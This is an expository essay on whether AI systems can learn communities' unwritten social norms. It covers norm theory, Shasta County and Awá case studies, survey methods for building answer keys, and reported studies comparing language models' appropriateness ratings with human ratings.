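# Whether AI Systems Can Grasp a Community's Unwritten Norms, and How to Test This Before Giving Them a Say in Its Decisions

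## What a community's written rules leave out

Communities such as villages, housing cooperatives, online forums and professional associations make decisions partly by written rules and partly by social norms. A social norm is a pattern of behaviour that people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who does not. Members learn most norms by living among other members and seldom write them down. Anyone considering giving an AI system a part in a community's decisions, whether as an adviser, a voter or the holder of a veto, therefore needs to know whether it can both read the rules and work out the norms.

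The AI systems considered here are mostly language models, computer programs that reply to text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. They learn to do this from an enormous quantity of existing writing, and their developers then adjust them further, partly using people's judgements of which answers are better. Norms that a community has never written down are missing from this material, except where they resemble norms that someone has described in other communities.

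### Norms, habits, conventions and laws

In *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a rule as a social norm in a population, for a certain type of situation, if enough members know that the rule exists and applies to such situations, and prefer to follow it in them provided that they hold two beliefs. The first is that enough other people follow the rule (an empirical expectation), and the second is that enough other people expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people will conform only if they also believe that others may reward or punish them.

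The condition "provided that" matters because someone who divides a cake equally where that is the custom may well take the larger slice on learning that nobody else divides equally. Bicchieri also separates the people who would follow a rule if their expectations were met from the people who follow it now, so a norm can exist while nobody is acting on it. Her example is the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. An observer who counted acts of reciprocity would have found few and wrongly concluded that the Ik had no norm of reciprocity.

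The definition distinguishes social norms from habits, conventions and laws. Brushing one's teeth is a habit, since people would do it whatever their neighbours did. Driving on the right is a convention because it depends on what others do, but matching them is in a driver's own interest, whereas a social norm often asks people to give something up. Laws are codified and carry formal penalties, while social norms may not be enforced at all, or may be enforced through informal sanctions ranging from gossip to open censure to ostracism. A sanction here is anything people do to penalise someone for breaking a norm, including responding with silence.

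Norms that forbid something are especially hard to learn, because when people follow them there is nothing to observe. Bicchieri's examples include not staring at passers-by and not touching someone you hardly know during a conversation, which foreigners discover by breaking them. Members' private opinions are also an unreliable guide, since most members may dislike a norm while each believes the others support it, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance.

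### Rules in form and rules in use

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, distinguished rules in form from rules in use. Rules in form are written in a community's documents, while rules in use are the ones its members actually follow and would cite to one another to justify their actions.

*Of Coase and Cattle* (Ellickson, 1986) documented a community in Shasta County, in northern California, whose unwritten norms differed from its written law. The law on straying cattle depended on where they strayed. In "open range" an owner generally owed nothing for damage his animals did by accident on unfenced land, while in "closed range" he was liable even if he had not been careless. From 1945 the county's elected board could close the range area by area, and it had done so dozens of times. Ellickson, a law professor,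 interviewed residents, mostly in 1982, to find out whether these changes had any effect.

Ellickson concluded that neighbours settled such disputes with hardly any reference to the law. Most cattlemen held that an owner is responsible for what his animals do, in open range as much as in closed. Under a further norm, which softened this one, a good neighbour puts up with minor damage, telephones the owner and helps to fetch the animal back. Ranchers fed one another's strays for weeks or months, at a cost of perhaps $10 to $100 an animal, and even those who knew they were legally entitled to payment virtually never asked for it. Ellickson counts the few victims who did invoke their legal rights among the county's deviants, because they broke their neighbours' norms.

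Ignorance of the law explains only part of this. Nineteen of 23 residents correctly named the kind of range they lived in, although Ellickson warns that his interviewees were unusually active in local politics. Lawyers, judges and insurance adjusters knew less than the ranchers did about where the boundaries ran. One of the four adjusters he interviewed believed the whole county was closed range, and others settled claims without checking. A newcomer who had the statute and the map would have predicted the outcomes of these disputes badly.

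The case is limited as evidence because it rests on one researcher's interviews about low-stakes disputes between people who expected to deal with one another for years. Ellickson ties the result to those conditions. The law also mattered more as quarrels grew worse. Residents moved from gossip and measured retaliation to complaints to the county, then to claims for compensation, and only at the end to lawsuits. Strangers with a lot of money at stake may follow the written law much more closely. The landowners could give many examples of neighbourly behaviour but never stated a general formula for it, which matters for any attempt to teach such norms to a machine. Knowledge of this kind, which people use without being able to put it fully into words, is called tacit knowledge.

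### How unwritten rules hold without a police force

In 2012 the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast published a model that explains this sort of order without assuming that anyone is public-spirited. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, restates the model.

The model starts from classification, a shared labelling of acts as punishable or not. The labels may come from an identifiable body such as a court. *Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) describes how they may equally come from talk around a fire that settles into a pattern people can predict. Ordinary members then punish the acts labelled punishable, including through mockery, criticism and refusal to cooperate. Importantly, those who punish include third parties, people whom the act did not injure but who respond because the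 community counts it as wrong. Once members can predict that others will punish an act, self-interest is enough to make them avoid it. Behaviour settles into a stable pattern that follows the shared labels, and observers call this pattern the community's norms.

Victims did most of the retaliating in Shasta County, but the county fits the model better than this suggests. The model covers communities where bystanders tolerate retaliation only when it agrees with the shared labels, and Shasta residents approved of getting even but not of going further. They had a metanorm, which is a norm about how to respond when someone breaks a norm, including who is entitled to respond.

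The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay leaves open the harder question of why anyone would take on the burden of punishing a wrong done to somebody else. People may have an inborn taste for it, punishing may itself be a norm with sanctions for those who shirk, or it may signal that one still supports the existing order. The model also requires members to punish the same acts, which gets harder as a group becomes larger and more varied. Hadfield argues that this is why societies develop courts and legislatures, whose rulings in turn depend on police, officials and citizens who choose to go along with them.

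Accounts of norms differ on how central punishment is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as regularities that social sanctions and pressure keep in place. Bicchieri holds that some people conform simply because they accept others' expectations of them as legitimate, and that a norm may go entirely unenforced. If she is right, a system that attends only to punishment will miss the norms that people keep out of a sense of obligation. Even on the Hadfield–Weingast account, there may be little punishment to observe in a community where the norms work, because hardly anyone breaks them.

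If norms are labels that sanctions make effective, as the model holds, a newcomer who wants to learn them has to notice when a sanction occurs, work out which behaviour drew it, and adjust. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay calls this ability normative competence. Working out which behaviour drew the sanction is likely to be the difficult part. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out that people mostly sanction one another through silence, avoidance or exclusion, which carry little information about which rule somebody broke. A member whose messages go unanswered, for example, knows that something is wrong but may not know which rule she broke.

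Competence in this sense is the ability to work out a community's norms, which is different from having a list of them. Hadfield claims that a person dropped into any human community, at any time, could figure out what was acceptable there by watching. This thought experiment probably overstates people's ability, given how slowly foreigners learn what not to do. But it sets the right target for a machine, which will need to learn the current norms when its list goes out of date. Competence also differs from compliance, since a system might predict disapproval perfectly and give it no weight.

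### Why a longer document does not close the gap

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that writing down more rules cannot fill every gap. They compare the objectives that developers give AI systems with the contracts that employers give workers. An ideal contract would specify the worker's reward for every action in every circumstance, but economists and legal scholars have long held that such contracts are routinely impossible. People cannot foresee every circumstance, or work out the best action in each one they do foresee. Drafting takes effort, and courts cannot verify some of the things that matter. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 seems complete, but it does not specify what happens if a hurricane wipes out the crop. Parties also leave some gaps deliberately, because they expect to renegotiate when they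 know more or prefer to let a judge decide later. AI developers face close parallels to most of these obstacles.

The paper's main example is a robot that developers have trained to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over because nothing in its objective concerns vases. A human mover walks around the vase, even though her contract doesn't mention vases either. She reads into the contract an implied term supplied by her community, which is that if she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose future work, or feel ashamed.

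One could try to write the community's norms into the system as well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think this as impossible as writing a complete contract, and they vary the example to show why. The boxes might contain medical equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase might be a sacred object, and the patients themselves might believe that breaking it will anger the gods and hinder their recovery. Norms have gaps of their own, moreover, and those who draft general principles often leave them general on purpose. Hadfield makes the point about constitutions, where a phrase such as "due process" is of little use without courts that settle what it requires. (She and others have proposed similar institutions for AI systems to consult.)

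Developers concede part of this. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) quotes the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its models, where the company grants that clear rules "fail to anticipate every situation", while judgement can adapt. Judgement does seem better suited to the case of the vase, but it still needs facts about the community, which a developer who has never heard of that community cannot supply.

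The argument concerns only complete specification. It rules out relying on the document alone, but a small community that wrote down its twenty most important norms would probably spare a newcomer most of the surprises. The comparison with workers is also imperfect, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge. The mover has a reputation and a livelihood to lose, and such penalties are difficult to transfer to a machine. Its developers would have to build in some equivalent of her reluctance to do what the community condemns.

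### Why arbitrary rules matter

A newcomer has to learn many norms by observation because their purpose doesn't reveal them. Every group needs some rule about sharing and some rule against violence, so a newcomer could infer those, but many norms meet no such need. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) call a rule "important" if one person's keeping it directly benefits somebody else, and "silly" if it does not. They insist that silly rules can still mean a great deal to those who keep them.

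They illustrate this with the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part over a grill, feathers included, keep the arrows warm and use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used nine, shooting most of their game with a shotgun. An AI system that inferred the purpose of an arrow and dropped the useless steps would make perfectly good arrows and violate the norms of the Awá. The evidence that these are norms comes from the treatment of one man who makes very long arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who does not socialise with the rest of the village. (The ethnographers call his arrows "another sign" of his estrangement, so the arrows may not have caused it.)

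Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also propose a reason why groups would keep silly rules. In their simulation, agents repeatedly choose whether to stay in a group, and staying benefits them only if more than half of the members punish violations. An agent that has counted α punishers and β non-punishers, including its starting assumptions, estimates the chance that the next bystander will punish as α/(α+β). Members of a settled group start with counts of 30 and 20, and members of a shaken group with 1.2 and 0.8, so both start with an estimate of 0.6. One bystander who fails to punish lowers the settled group's estimate only to 0.59, but lowers the shaken group's to 0.4, where staying no longer seems worthwhile. Silly rules give agents more chances to see whether others enforce rules, with little added burden, so agents misled by one such failure can correct their estimate.

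In groups of 100 agents where silly rules governed nine interactions in ten, about 75% of the groups survived for 250 time steps after such a shock, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When the true share of punishers fell to 40%, so that leaving was the right choice, the groups with many silly rules broke up sooner. When signalling a readiness to punish was more burdensome, these groups instead shrank and collapsed more often than others. Simulations with such simple agents cannot establish why real communities have dress codes, though *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to agents that learn through trial and reward.

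The distinction between silly and important rules matters for an AI system whether or not this explanation is correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe two errors that a system would make if it missed this distinction. It would expect silly rules to be as constant across communities as important ones, though silly rules can vary for any reason or none. It would also treat every rule it saw people enforce as equally serious, so in an emergency, when nobody can follow every rule, it might neglect safety as readily as etiquette.

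### Norms, relationships, and values that are not for trade

A hypothetical housing cooperative of 60 households is thinking of letting an AI system allocate its repair fund. It has three written bylaws about the fund, and each works differently in practice because of an unwritten norm.

| Written bylaw (invented) | Unwritten norm (invented) | What happens in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Any household may apply by sending the repair committee a form and an estimate. | Applicants first pin a handwritten copy in the laundry room, although the committee e-mails every form to all members anyway. | The committee keeps finding queries about forms that nobody pinned up. |
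| The committee pays for urgent repairs first, and for equally urgent ones in order of receipt. | A household that has drawn on the fund in the past two years lets others go first, unless the repair concerns heat, water or safety. | Order of receipt settles little, and people who insist on it find their neighbours cool towards them. |
| Any member may object to an award within 14 days, and a general meeting then votes. | Nobody objects formally before speaking to the applicant in private. | A member who goes straight to the meeting usually loses the vote, even with a good case. |

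The laundry-room copy is a silly rule, and nobody could work it out by reasoning about repairs. The norm about objections is a metanorm, and it resembles the Shasta ranchers' attitude to lawsuits.

A newcomer who had learned all three norms would still not know enough, because norms apply to people who have histories with one another. Ellickson found that Shasta neighbours kept rough mental accounts of who owed whom, covering water, fences, fires and social life as well as cattle. One man, whom he calls Larry Brennan, lost hay worth $300 to $500 to another man's cattle and turned down replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the other man in his debt. Anyone who knew the norms but not the accounts would have misread the refusal as generosity. In the cooperative, a complete list of the norms would also leave out facts about relationships. Suppose that a retired plumber has fixed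 his neighbours' taps for years without charge, so nobody minds if he applies out of turn. Suppose also that two households on the third floor have not spoken since a leak in 2019, so members discount any objection that one makes against the other.

Most of the cooperative's norms bend when they become too burdensome to keep, but members will not trade away certain values, just as the owners of the sacred vase would protect it even if their own treatment suffered. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention fair treatment and the care of one's own children as things that people value and cannot fully trade. Suppose the cooperative is committed to keeping every household heated in winter, whatever the repair costs and however much the household owes. A system that had watched the committee for several mild years might never have seen this commitment tested. It could then propose leaving one flat's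 broken boiler until spring and spending the money saved on eleven smaller repairs. The bylaws might permit this if the committee had graded the boiler no more urgent than the rest and its form had arrived last, but many members would be offended that anyone had suggested it.

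## Establishing what the unwritten norms are, so that answers can be marked

A tester has to establish the right answers before marking an AI system's answers about the housing cooperative. The tester can check answers about the bylaws against their text, but no document says that a household that has recently drawn on the repair fund should let others go first. To establish norms like this one, the tester can ask members directly, pay them to guess what other members will say, review the record of whom the community has penalised, or send an outsider to watch. These four methods can produce different results for the same question, partly because each has its own errors and partly because they measure different things.

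### Asking members directly

Direct questions are cheap and quick, but a question such as "Is this acceptable here?" runs several things together. One resident will answer with her own opinion, another with what he supposes his neighbours think, and a third with what people usually do. Bicchieri, Lindemans and Jiang (2014), in *A structured approach to a diagnostic of collective practices*, wrote a separate question for each. Their example is child marriage, which scholars had variously called a norm, a custom and a moral imperative without a theory to tell these apart. They would ask a father:

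- at what age his daughters married;
- what advantages and disadvantages a father gets from marrying a girl early;
- how many of 100 local married women aged 18 to 25 he thinks married before they were 18;
- whether he himself thinks it good that some girls do;
- how many of 100 local men aged 40 or over he thinks consider it good.

If fathers have strong practical reasons to marry their daughters early, such as a smaller dowry, each may just be doing what suits his family. If they strongly approve of early marriage themselves, the practice may be a moral rule. If neither is true, but fathers expect most others to do the same, the practice is probably a norm. It is probably a social norm if they also think others approve of it, and otherwise a descriptive norm, which people follow only because others do.

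These diagnoses are provisional, because a father can have all of these motives at once. The test is whether he would act differently if he expected something different of other people. Bicchieri and colleagues propose to find out by changing those expectations, either in an experiment or in a vignette (a short invented situation). In the cooperative, a tester could describe two buildings to each resident. In one, most applicants pin up a copy of their form and most neighbours mind if somebody doesn't. In the other, hardly anyone pins one up and nobody minds. A resident who would pin up her form in both buildings has a habit, or perhaps a principle about openness. One who would do so only in the first is following a norm. Further versions that vary practice and approval separately would show which of them matters to her.

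Members may also distort their answers. Bicchieri and colleagues warn that people may tell an aid organisation what it wants to hear, or say what their village would want them to say. They favour a technique in which each respondent secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" on tails whatever the truth, and answers honestly on heads. Nobody else can tell whether the coin dictated a particular "yes", but the number of people who would honestly say "no" should be about double the number who do. This method protects privacy but makes the results less precise. If 8 of 20 residents would honestly say "no", about four of them will toss heads and say so, but chance will typically put the doubled estimate out by about three people. If 800 of 2,000 residents would say "no", the estimate will typically be out by only about 28.

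### Paying members to guess one another's answers

Respondents who guess about their neighbours have little reason to think hard, and may project their own opinions. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), addressed this by paying for good guesses. Their respondents read about a person facing a choice and rated each possible action on a four-point scale, from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The researchers then drew one action at random and paid a bonus to everyone whose rating matched the most common one in the session. A respondent therefore did best by giving the rating she expected from others, even if she disagreed with it. The scale had no neutral option, because people trying to match one another might all settle on the middle.

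Krupka and Weber tried this on 199 people, using two versions of a game. In the standard version, one person has $10 and may give any of it to a stranger who has nothing. In the other, both start with $5, and the first person may give or take money. On an appropriateness scale from −1 to 1, leaving the stranger with $2 scored −0.44 when it meant giving $2, but −0.67 when it meant taking $3. The ratings helped predict how a separate group played the two versions. Krupka and Weber estimate that people were willing to give up roughly $5 to do something appropriate rather than something inappropriate, so people act on what the ratings measure.

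The method works only if members broadly agree about what is appropriate and use that agreement to guess each other's answers. Without a shared norm, they may match on something else, such as the sums of money involved. The method also rewards members for giving the answer they expect from each other, so it cannot show whether they privately agree with that answer.

The payment may not be worth the trouble. Huffman, Kohno and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring social norm variation across contexts*, repeated the test online with 751 Americans and compared it with simpler methods. Respondents again rated taking as worse than giving, but the ratings were much the same with and without the bonus. About half of those using the Krupka–Weber method misunderstood the task at first. People asked directly how socially appropriate each action was, with no bonus, rated taking and giving about 0.43 points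 apart, compared with 0.22 under the Krupka–Weber method. Their ratings also predicted the original players' choices best, though by a small margin. Huffman and colleagues caution that direct ratings may do worse where a norm is controversial, because people's own opinions are then more likely to influence their answers.

Another approach is to ask some people for their own opinions and then pay others to guess them, which lets researchers see where the guesses are wrong. Bicchieri and colleagues describe an experiment in which one player could split $10 equally with another, keep $8 of it, or let a coin toss decide between the two. The players who made the choice guessed, on average, that 79% of recipients would call the coin toss fair, but 52% did. They guessed that 10% would call the $8–$2 split fair, and 22% did.

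*Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* (2026) argues that it overstates the case to say such experiments measure social norms, and that they show only how beliefs about norms relate to behaviour. That may be enough for an answer key, provided the tester treats a rating as a record of what members believe and checks it against what members do.

### Sanction records and outside observers

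A record of sanctions shows what members have penalised, which is harder to fake than an opinion. *Diagnosing norms and norm change in rural Bangladesh* (2023), which applies Bicchieri's framework in the field, treats sanctions as a key indicator of a social norm. If a committee or forum already keeps a log, collecting the record takes almost no effort.

But logs mostly contain formal penalties, and many breaches draw no penalty. In a survey by Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, raters expected strangers to do nothing in response to a breach about 60% of the time. Norms that everybody keeps are also missing from a log. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, note that studies of posts removed by moderators can seldom assess specific rules. The cooperative's log might even be misleading. It would show that the repair committee questioned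 the estimate on one form and a date on another, and only someone who already knew about the laundry room would see what the two had in common.

An outsider who spends months in a community can notice things that no log records, such as who has stopped greeting whom, and can ask about them while people still remember. This is the most expensive source, and its findings depend heavily on one person's judgement, as Ellickson's did in Shasta County. It is also easier to observe what people do than why they do it. Bicchieri and colleagues stress that watching a widespread practice cannot show whether it is a norm, a custom or the result of people independently reaching the same decision. People in a small, close-knit place may also feel obliged to describe their neighbours favourably. A second observer, working independently, would at least show how much the findings depend on the observer.

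### When members are wrong about one another

Sources can also conflict because members misjudge what other members think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The best-known evidence comes from studies of student drinking that the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller published in 1993. They asked students from all four years of college how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable the average student was. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) summarises the results. Students rated themselves as less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends, and they overestimated how much other students agreed with one another. A representative group cannot on average be less comfortable than its own average, so the students were misjudging each other. Over time, male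 students' private attitudes shifted towards the one they had wrongly attributed to everyone else.

An earlier survey, which Schroeder and Prentice also report, shows how large the error can be. Almost two-thirds of the students said that getting drunk occasionally was fine if it didn't interfere with grades or responsibilities, and fewer than 20% chose either of two more permissive statements. Yet over 60% said that one of those two statements described the general attitude on campus.

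A system that learned this campus's norms from parties, jokes and group chats would probably conclude that students approved of heavy drinking, because it would learn the norm they professed and miss their actual opinions. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) makes this objection to any method that takes people's stated preferences about norms at face value, because a machine built that way will follow norms that many members would like to abandon. The machine might also help preserve those norms, since repeating the supposed consensus gives doubters another reason to stay silent.

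The professed norm is still a real norm by Bicchieri's definition, because students expected others to drink and to approve of drinking, and many acted accordingly. A newcomer who ignored it because most students privately disliked it might still have suffered socially. A tester therefore needs two answer keys, one for how members expect each other to react and one for what they privately think. A system that only has to predict reactions can work from the first, but one that votes on members' behalf needs both.

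Nor can a tester assume that people always overestimate support for the more permissive view, or correct the error by a fixed amount. *COVID-19, normative attitudes and pluralistic ignorance in employer-employee relationships* (2022) compares 4,609 respondents' own attitudes with those they attributed to most employees. On four questions, the average they gave for the majority was higher than their own. On the fifth, about disclosing where one had been on holiday, it was lower, at 2.19 against 2.74 on a four-point scale. A small community can measure the gap for itself. Reed College's *Pluralistic Ignorance* reports such comparisons for its own students, who in 2024 put their caffeine intake at 2.77 on a nine-step scale and the average student's at 4.44. (That is an error about what others do, so it does not show that students misjudged what others approve of.)

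Measuring a norm can weaken it if members learn the results. Schroeder and Prentice randomly assigned 452 new students to one of two kinds of discussion during their early days on campus. Some groups discussed how students misjudge each other's comfort with drinking, and others discussed making responsible decisions. Among the students questioned again four to six months later, those from the first kind of group reported drinking significantly less. Schroeder and Prentice also found signs that this discussion had weakened the norm's influence on students. If the cooperative publishes its answer key, members may learn that few of them care about a norm and stop following it. The tester would then have to collect the answers again.

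### Whose norms count, and how far members agree

Every answer key depends on whom the tester asked. Bicchieri and colleagues use the term reference network for the people whose conduct and opinions influence someone's choice, such as neighbouring families, village elders and relatives elsewhere. Their question about 100 local men aged 40 or over is meant to capture the opinions that fathers go by, but it leaves out the girls themselves. The answers might predict quite well what fathers will do, but they would be a poor basis for deciding what the village wants. The cooperative would face a milder version of this problem in deciding whether to include subtenants, teenagers and owners who live elsewhere. The community should decide who counts before the tester collects any ratings, because no statistical method can determine this.

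Sometimes it makes little difference whom researchers ask about a norm. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, used the Krupka–Weber method separately with people in the giver's role, people in the receiver's role and people with nothing at stake, and found that the norms were stable across the three groups. But this was a simple game about sharing money, and Krupka and Weber mention a study of a real firm in which financial advisers and their supervisors perceived different norms about how to treat clients.

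Averages can hide this sort of division. In Krupka and Weber's data, giving the stranger $4 out of $10 scored 0.14 and giving away the whole $10 scored 0.18, so the two look about equally acceptable. But 61% of respondents rated the $4 gift "somewhat appropriate", while 43% rated the $10 gift "very appropriate" and 26% rated it "very inappropriate". Marking a system right for saying that giving everything away is mildly acceptable would reward an answer that few respondents gave. To detect multiple or conflicting norms, *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* (2021) recorded each participant's expectations as a distribution on each of 28 days.

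Disagreement also limits how well anyone can score. A tester can estimate this limit by marking each member as if she were the system, checking whether her rating agrees with the majority view among the other members. The share who agree, averaged over many vignettes, is the human ceiling. If members match the rest 80% of the time, a system that also scores 80% does as well as a typical member. The word "ceiling" is slightly misleading, since a system that always gives the majority's answer will beat typical members, who each disagree with the majority about something.

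### Twenty residents and one vignette

Suppose the tester asks one resident from each of 20 households in the cooperative about an invented case. A household that received money from the repair fund last year applies for a new balcony door. It insists on keeping its place in the queue ahead of a neighbour who applied a day later and has never used the fund. Each resident privately rates this conduct from 1 to 4, then guesses the most common rating among the others.

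| | Residents' own ratings | Their guesses about the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very inappropriate | 4 | 11 |
| 2, somewhat inappropriate | 4 | 7 |
| 3, somewhat appropriate | 9 | 2 |
| 4, very appropriate | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 2.55 | 1.55 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Leave-one-out agreement | 60% | 90% |

The residents' own ratings average (4×1 + 4×2 + 9×3 + 3×4) ÷ 20, or 2.55. The standard deviation, which measures how far ratings typically lie from the average, is larger for their opinions than for their guesses.

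The tester counts ratings of 1 and 2 as disapproval and ratings of 3 and 4 as approval, so 12 residents approve and 8 disapprove. The tester then compares each resident with the majority of the other 19. That majority approves whether the resident left out is an approver (11 to 8) or a disapprover (12 to 7), so only the 12 approvers match it, and agreement is 60%. The same procedure gives 18 out of 20, or 90%, for the residents' guesses.

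The gap between private and presumed opinion is a full point. Most residents approve of the household's conduct, but 18 of the 20 think their neighbours disapprove, and only two guessed the most common rating correctly. If the tester had paid residents to match each other's ratings, the results would probably have resembled the right-hand column and hidden the private opinions in the left. A system that predicted disapproval would agree with nearly all the residents' guesses about their neighbours but be wrong about most residents' own opinions.

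The tester should keep each resident's own rating and her guess at her neighbours' rating, as well as the gap between them. Researchers often subtract the first from the second to get a discrepancy score, but *I Want to but I Won't* (2017), a study of attitudes to paternity leave in Japan, points out that such scores lump together people in different positions. A resident who rates the conduct 4 and guesses 3 gets the same score as one who rates it 2 and guesses 1, although the first believes that her neighbours approve and the second believes that they strongly disapprove.

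Agreement of only 60% might mean that residents answered carelessly, or that they are split into two camps. Suppose the tester finds that the ten longest-standing residents gave an average rating of 1.9, with seven disapproving, while the ten newest averaged 3.2, with nine approving. Then 16 of the 20 residents, or 80%, agree with the majority of their own group. Much of the disagreement is therefore between new and long-standing residents, and the overall average of 2.55 describes neither group well. The tester could keep a separate answer key for each group, or drop the vignette from the scored test and use it to see whether the system detects the division.

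Twenty ratings is also a small sample. With 20 of 60 households answering, the 60% figure would typically be off by about nine percentage points by chance alone, so asking all 60 could show that the apparent majority is actually a minority. A single vignette cannot establish a ceiling for the whole test.

### Choosing sources for small and large communities

A community of 60 households can avoid the sampling problem by asking everyone. Private paper ballots would probably work best, with one question about the member's own view and one about the others' views. Bonuses for matching answers seem less suitable, because neighbours can discuss their answers, and the coin toss is too imprecise for such small numbers. Handwriting or a strong opinion could identify someone, so an outsider should collect and count the ballots. The outsider should first interview a range of members, including some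 who have quarrelled with the committee, because a ballot can only cover norms that somebody has thought to put on it. The sanctions that people remember are useful as subjects for vignettes, but there will be too few to mark a system against.

For an online forum with 50,000 members, the log of removed posts and warnings is a good source of possible norms. The tester can then ask a random sample of members about them. Huffman and colleagues paid participants $3.73 each on average, so at that rate 300 respondents would cost about $1,100 before fees. A single forum can afford such a survey, though Leibmann and colleagues, who were comparing thousands of communities, observe that surveys do not scale well. The sample should include enough newcomers, moderators and occasional visitors to compare their ratings, since a large community is more likely to contain groups with different norms. Where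 a norm is controversial, the two-stage method is worth the extra work because it records both private opinions and guesses about them. For uncontroversial norms, Huffman and colleagues' results suggest that simply asking members what is socially appropriate would work about as well.

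## Testing knowledge of norms shared across a society

The easiest norms to test are those that most of a society shares, such as not shouting at a funeral. A tester can build the answer key by surveying strangers online. Language models have also had many chances to learn such norms, because people mention them in novels, advice columns and complaints.

Early projects relied on judgements that people wrote for the purpose. Social Chemistry 101, a dataset from around 2020, contains short rules of thumb that paid workers wrote about everyday situations. Delphi, a model that the Allen Institute for AI put online in 2021, was trained on such material to label acts as acceptable or not. Both are now mainly of historical interest. Newer tests compare a model's judgements of how appropriate an act is with the range of judgements that people give.

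### Predicting how Americans rate everyday behaviour

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours, including belching, flirting and praying aloud, with 15 situations, including a bus, a church and a job interview, to produce 555 scenarios. The study also happened to have 555 participants, all from the United States. Each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), so each scenario received about 40 ratings. With so few ratings, an average would typically be off by about 0.3 points by chance, so even a perfect predictor would have shown some error.

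The researchers then asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to estimate the average rating that Americans would give each scenario. They asked five times per scenario and averaged the answers. These estimates explained 89% of the variance in the human averages, so they largely captured which scenarios people rated higher than others. They differed from the human averages by 0.68 points on average, a smaller gap than for any of the 555 participants' own ratings.

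The model had one small advantage because it could answer 6.43 where a person had to choose 6 or 7. When Strimling and colleagues rounded its estimates to whole numbers, two participants beat it. They repeated the test in August 2025 on three newer models.

| Model | People beaten | People beaten, rounded | Average error | Average error, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 100% | 99.6% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
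| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.5% | 98.7% | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

GPT-5 explained slightly more of the variance than GPT-4.5 (91%) but had a larger average error. This can happen because a model that rated every scenario one point too high would still rank them all perfectly. Testers should report both measures, since a system that ranks conduct correctly may still judge all of it too strictly or too leniently.

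The largest error was GPT-4.5's estimate of 3.02 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.72 on average. The three later models did not make this error. The phrase leaves it unclear where the friend is, so GPT-4.5 may have misread the scenario rather than misjudged a norm.

Errors were more widespread for reading in church. People gave it 6.43, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also too low, by 4.08 and 1.51 points, and GPT-5 was too high by 1.62. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the models treated reading as a private distraction from the service, while the respondents thought of hymns and scripture. All four models also underrated mumbling at the movies, perhaps because "mumbling" sounds bad, although it is probably the least disruptive way to talk in a cinema. The researchers acknowledge that these explanations are guesses.

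The errors were correlated for every pair of models, with coefficients between 0.29 and 0.60, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When one model overrated a scenario, the others tended to overrate it too. Asking a second model is therefore a weaker check than asking a second person.

### Why an estimate of the average beats individual opinions

The claim that models beat nearly everyone needs qualifying, because the models and the people did different tasks. The model estimated the group's average, while each person gave their own opinion, and the researchers measured how far that opinion was from the average. An invented example with five raters and five scenarios shows how much this difference matters.

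| | A | B | C | D | E | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 1.2 |
| Rater 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Rater 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Rater 4 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Rater 5 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Group average | 7 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 | |
| Model's estimate | 6.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 6.8 | 3.8 | 0.8 |

The model never matches the group average, while in every scenario one of the five raters matches it exactly. But it is a different rater each time, and each is one or two points off in the other four scenarios, so the model beats all five overall. Suppose the raters know the group averages perfectly and were just giving their own opinions. If the researchers had asked them to estimate the averages instead, they would have made no errors and the model would have come last. The raters' "errors" in this example measure how much they disagree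 with one another, not how well they know the norm.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but defend the comparison. They argue that people who rate how appropriate an act is are mostly reporting what they take the shared standard to be, so people and models are estimating the same thing. In support, they cite research on pluralistic ignorance, which shows that people try to infer others' attitudes when they make social judgements.

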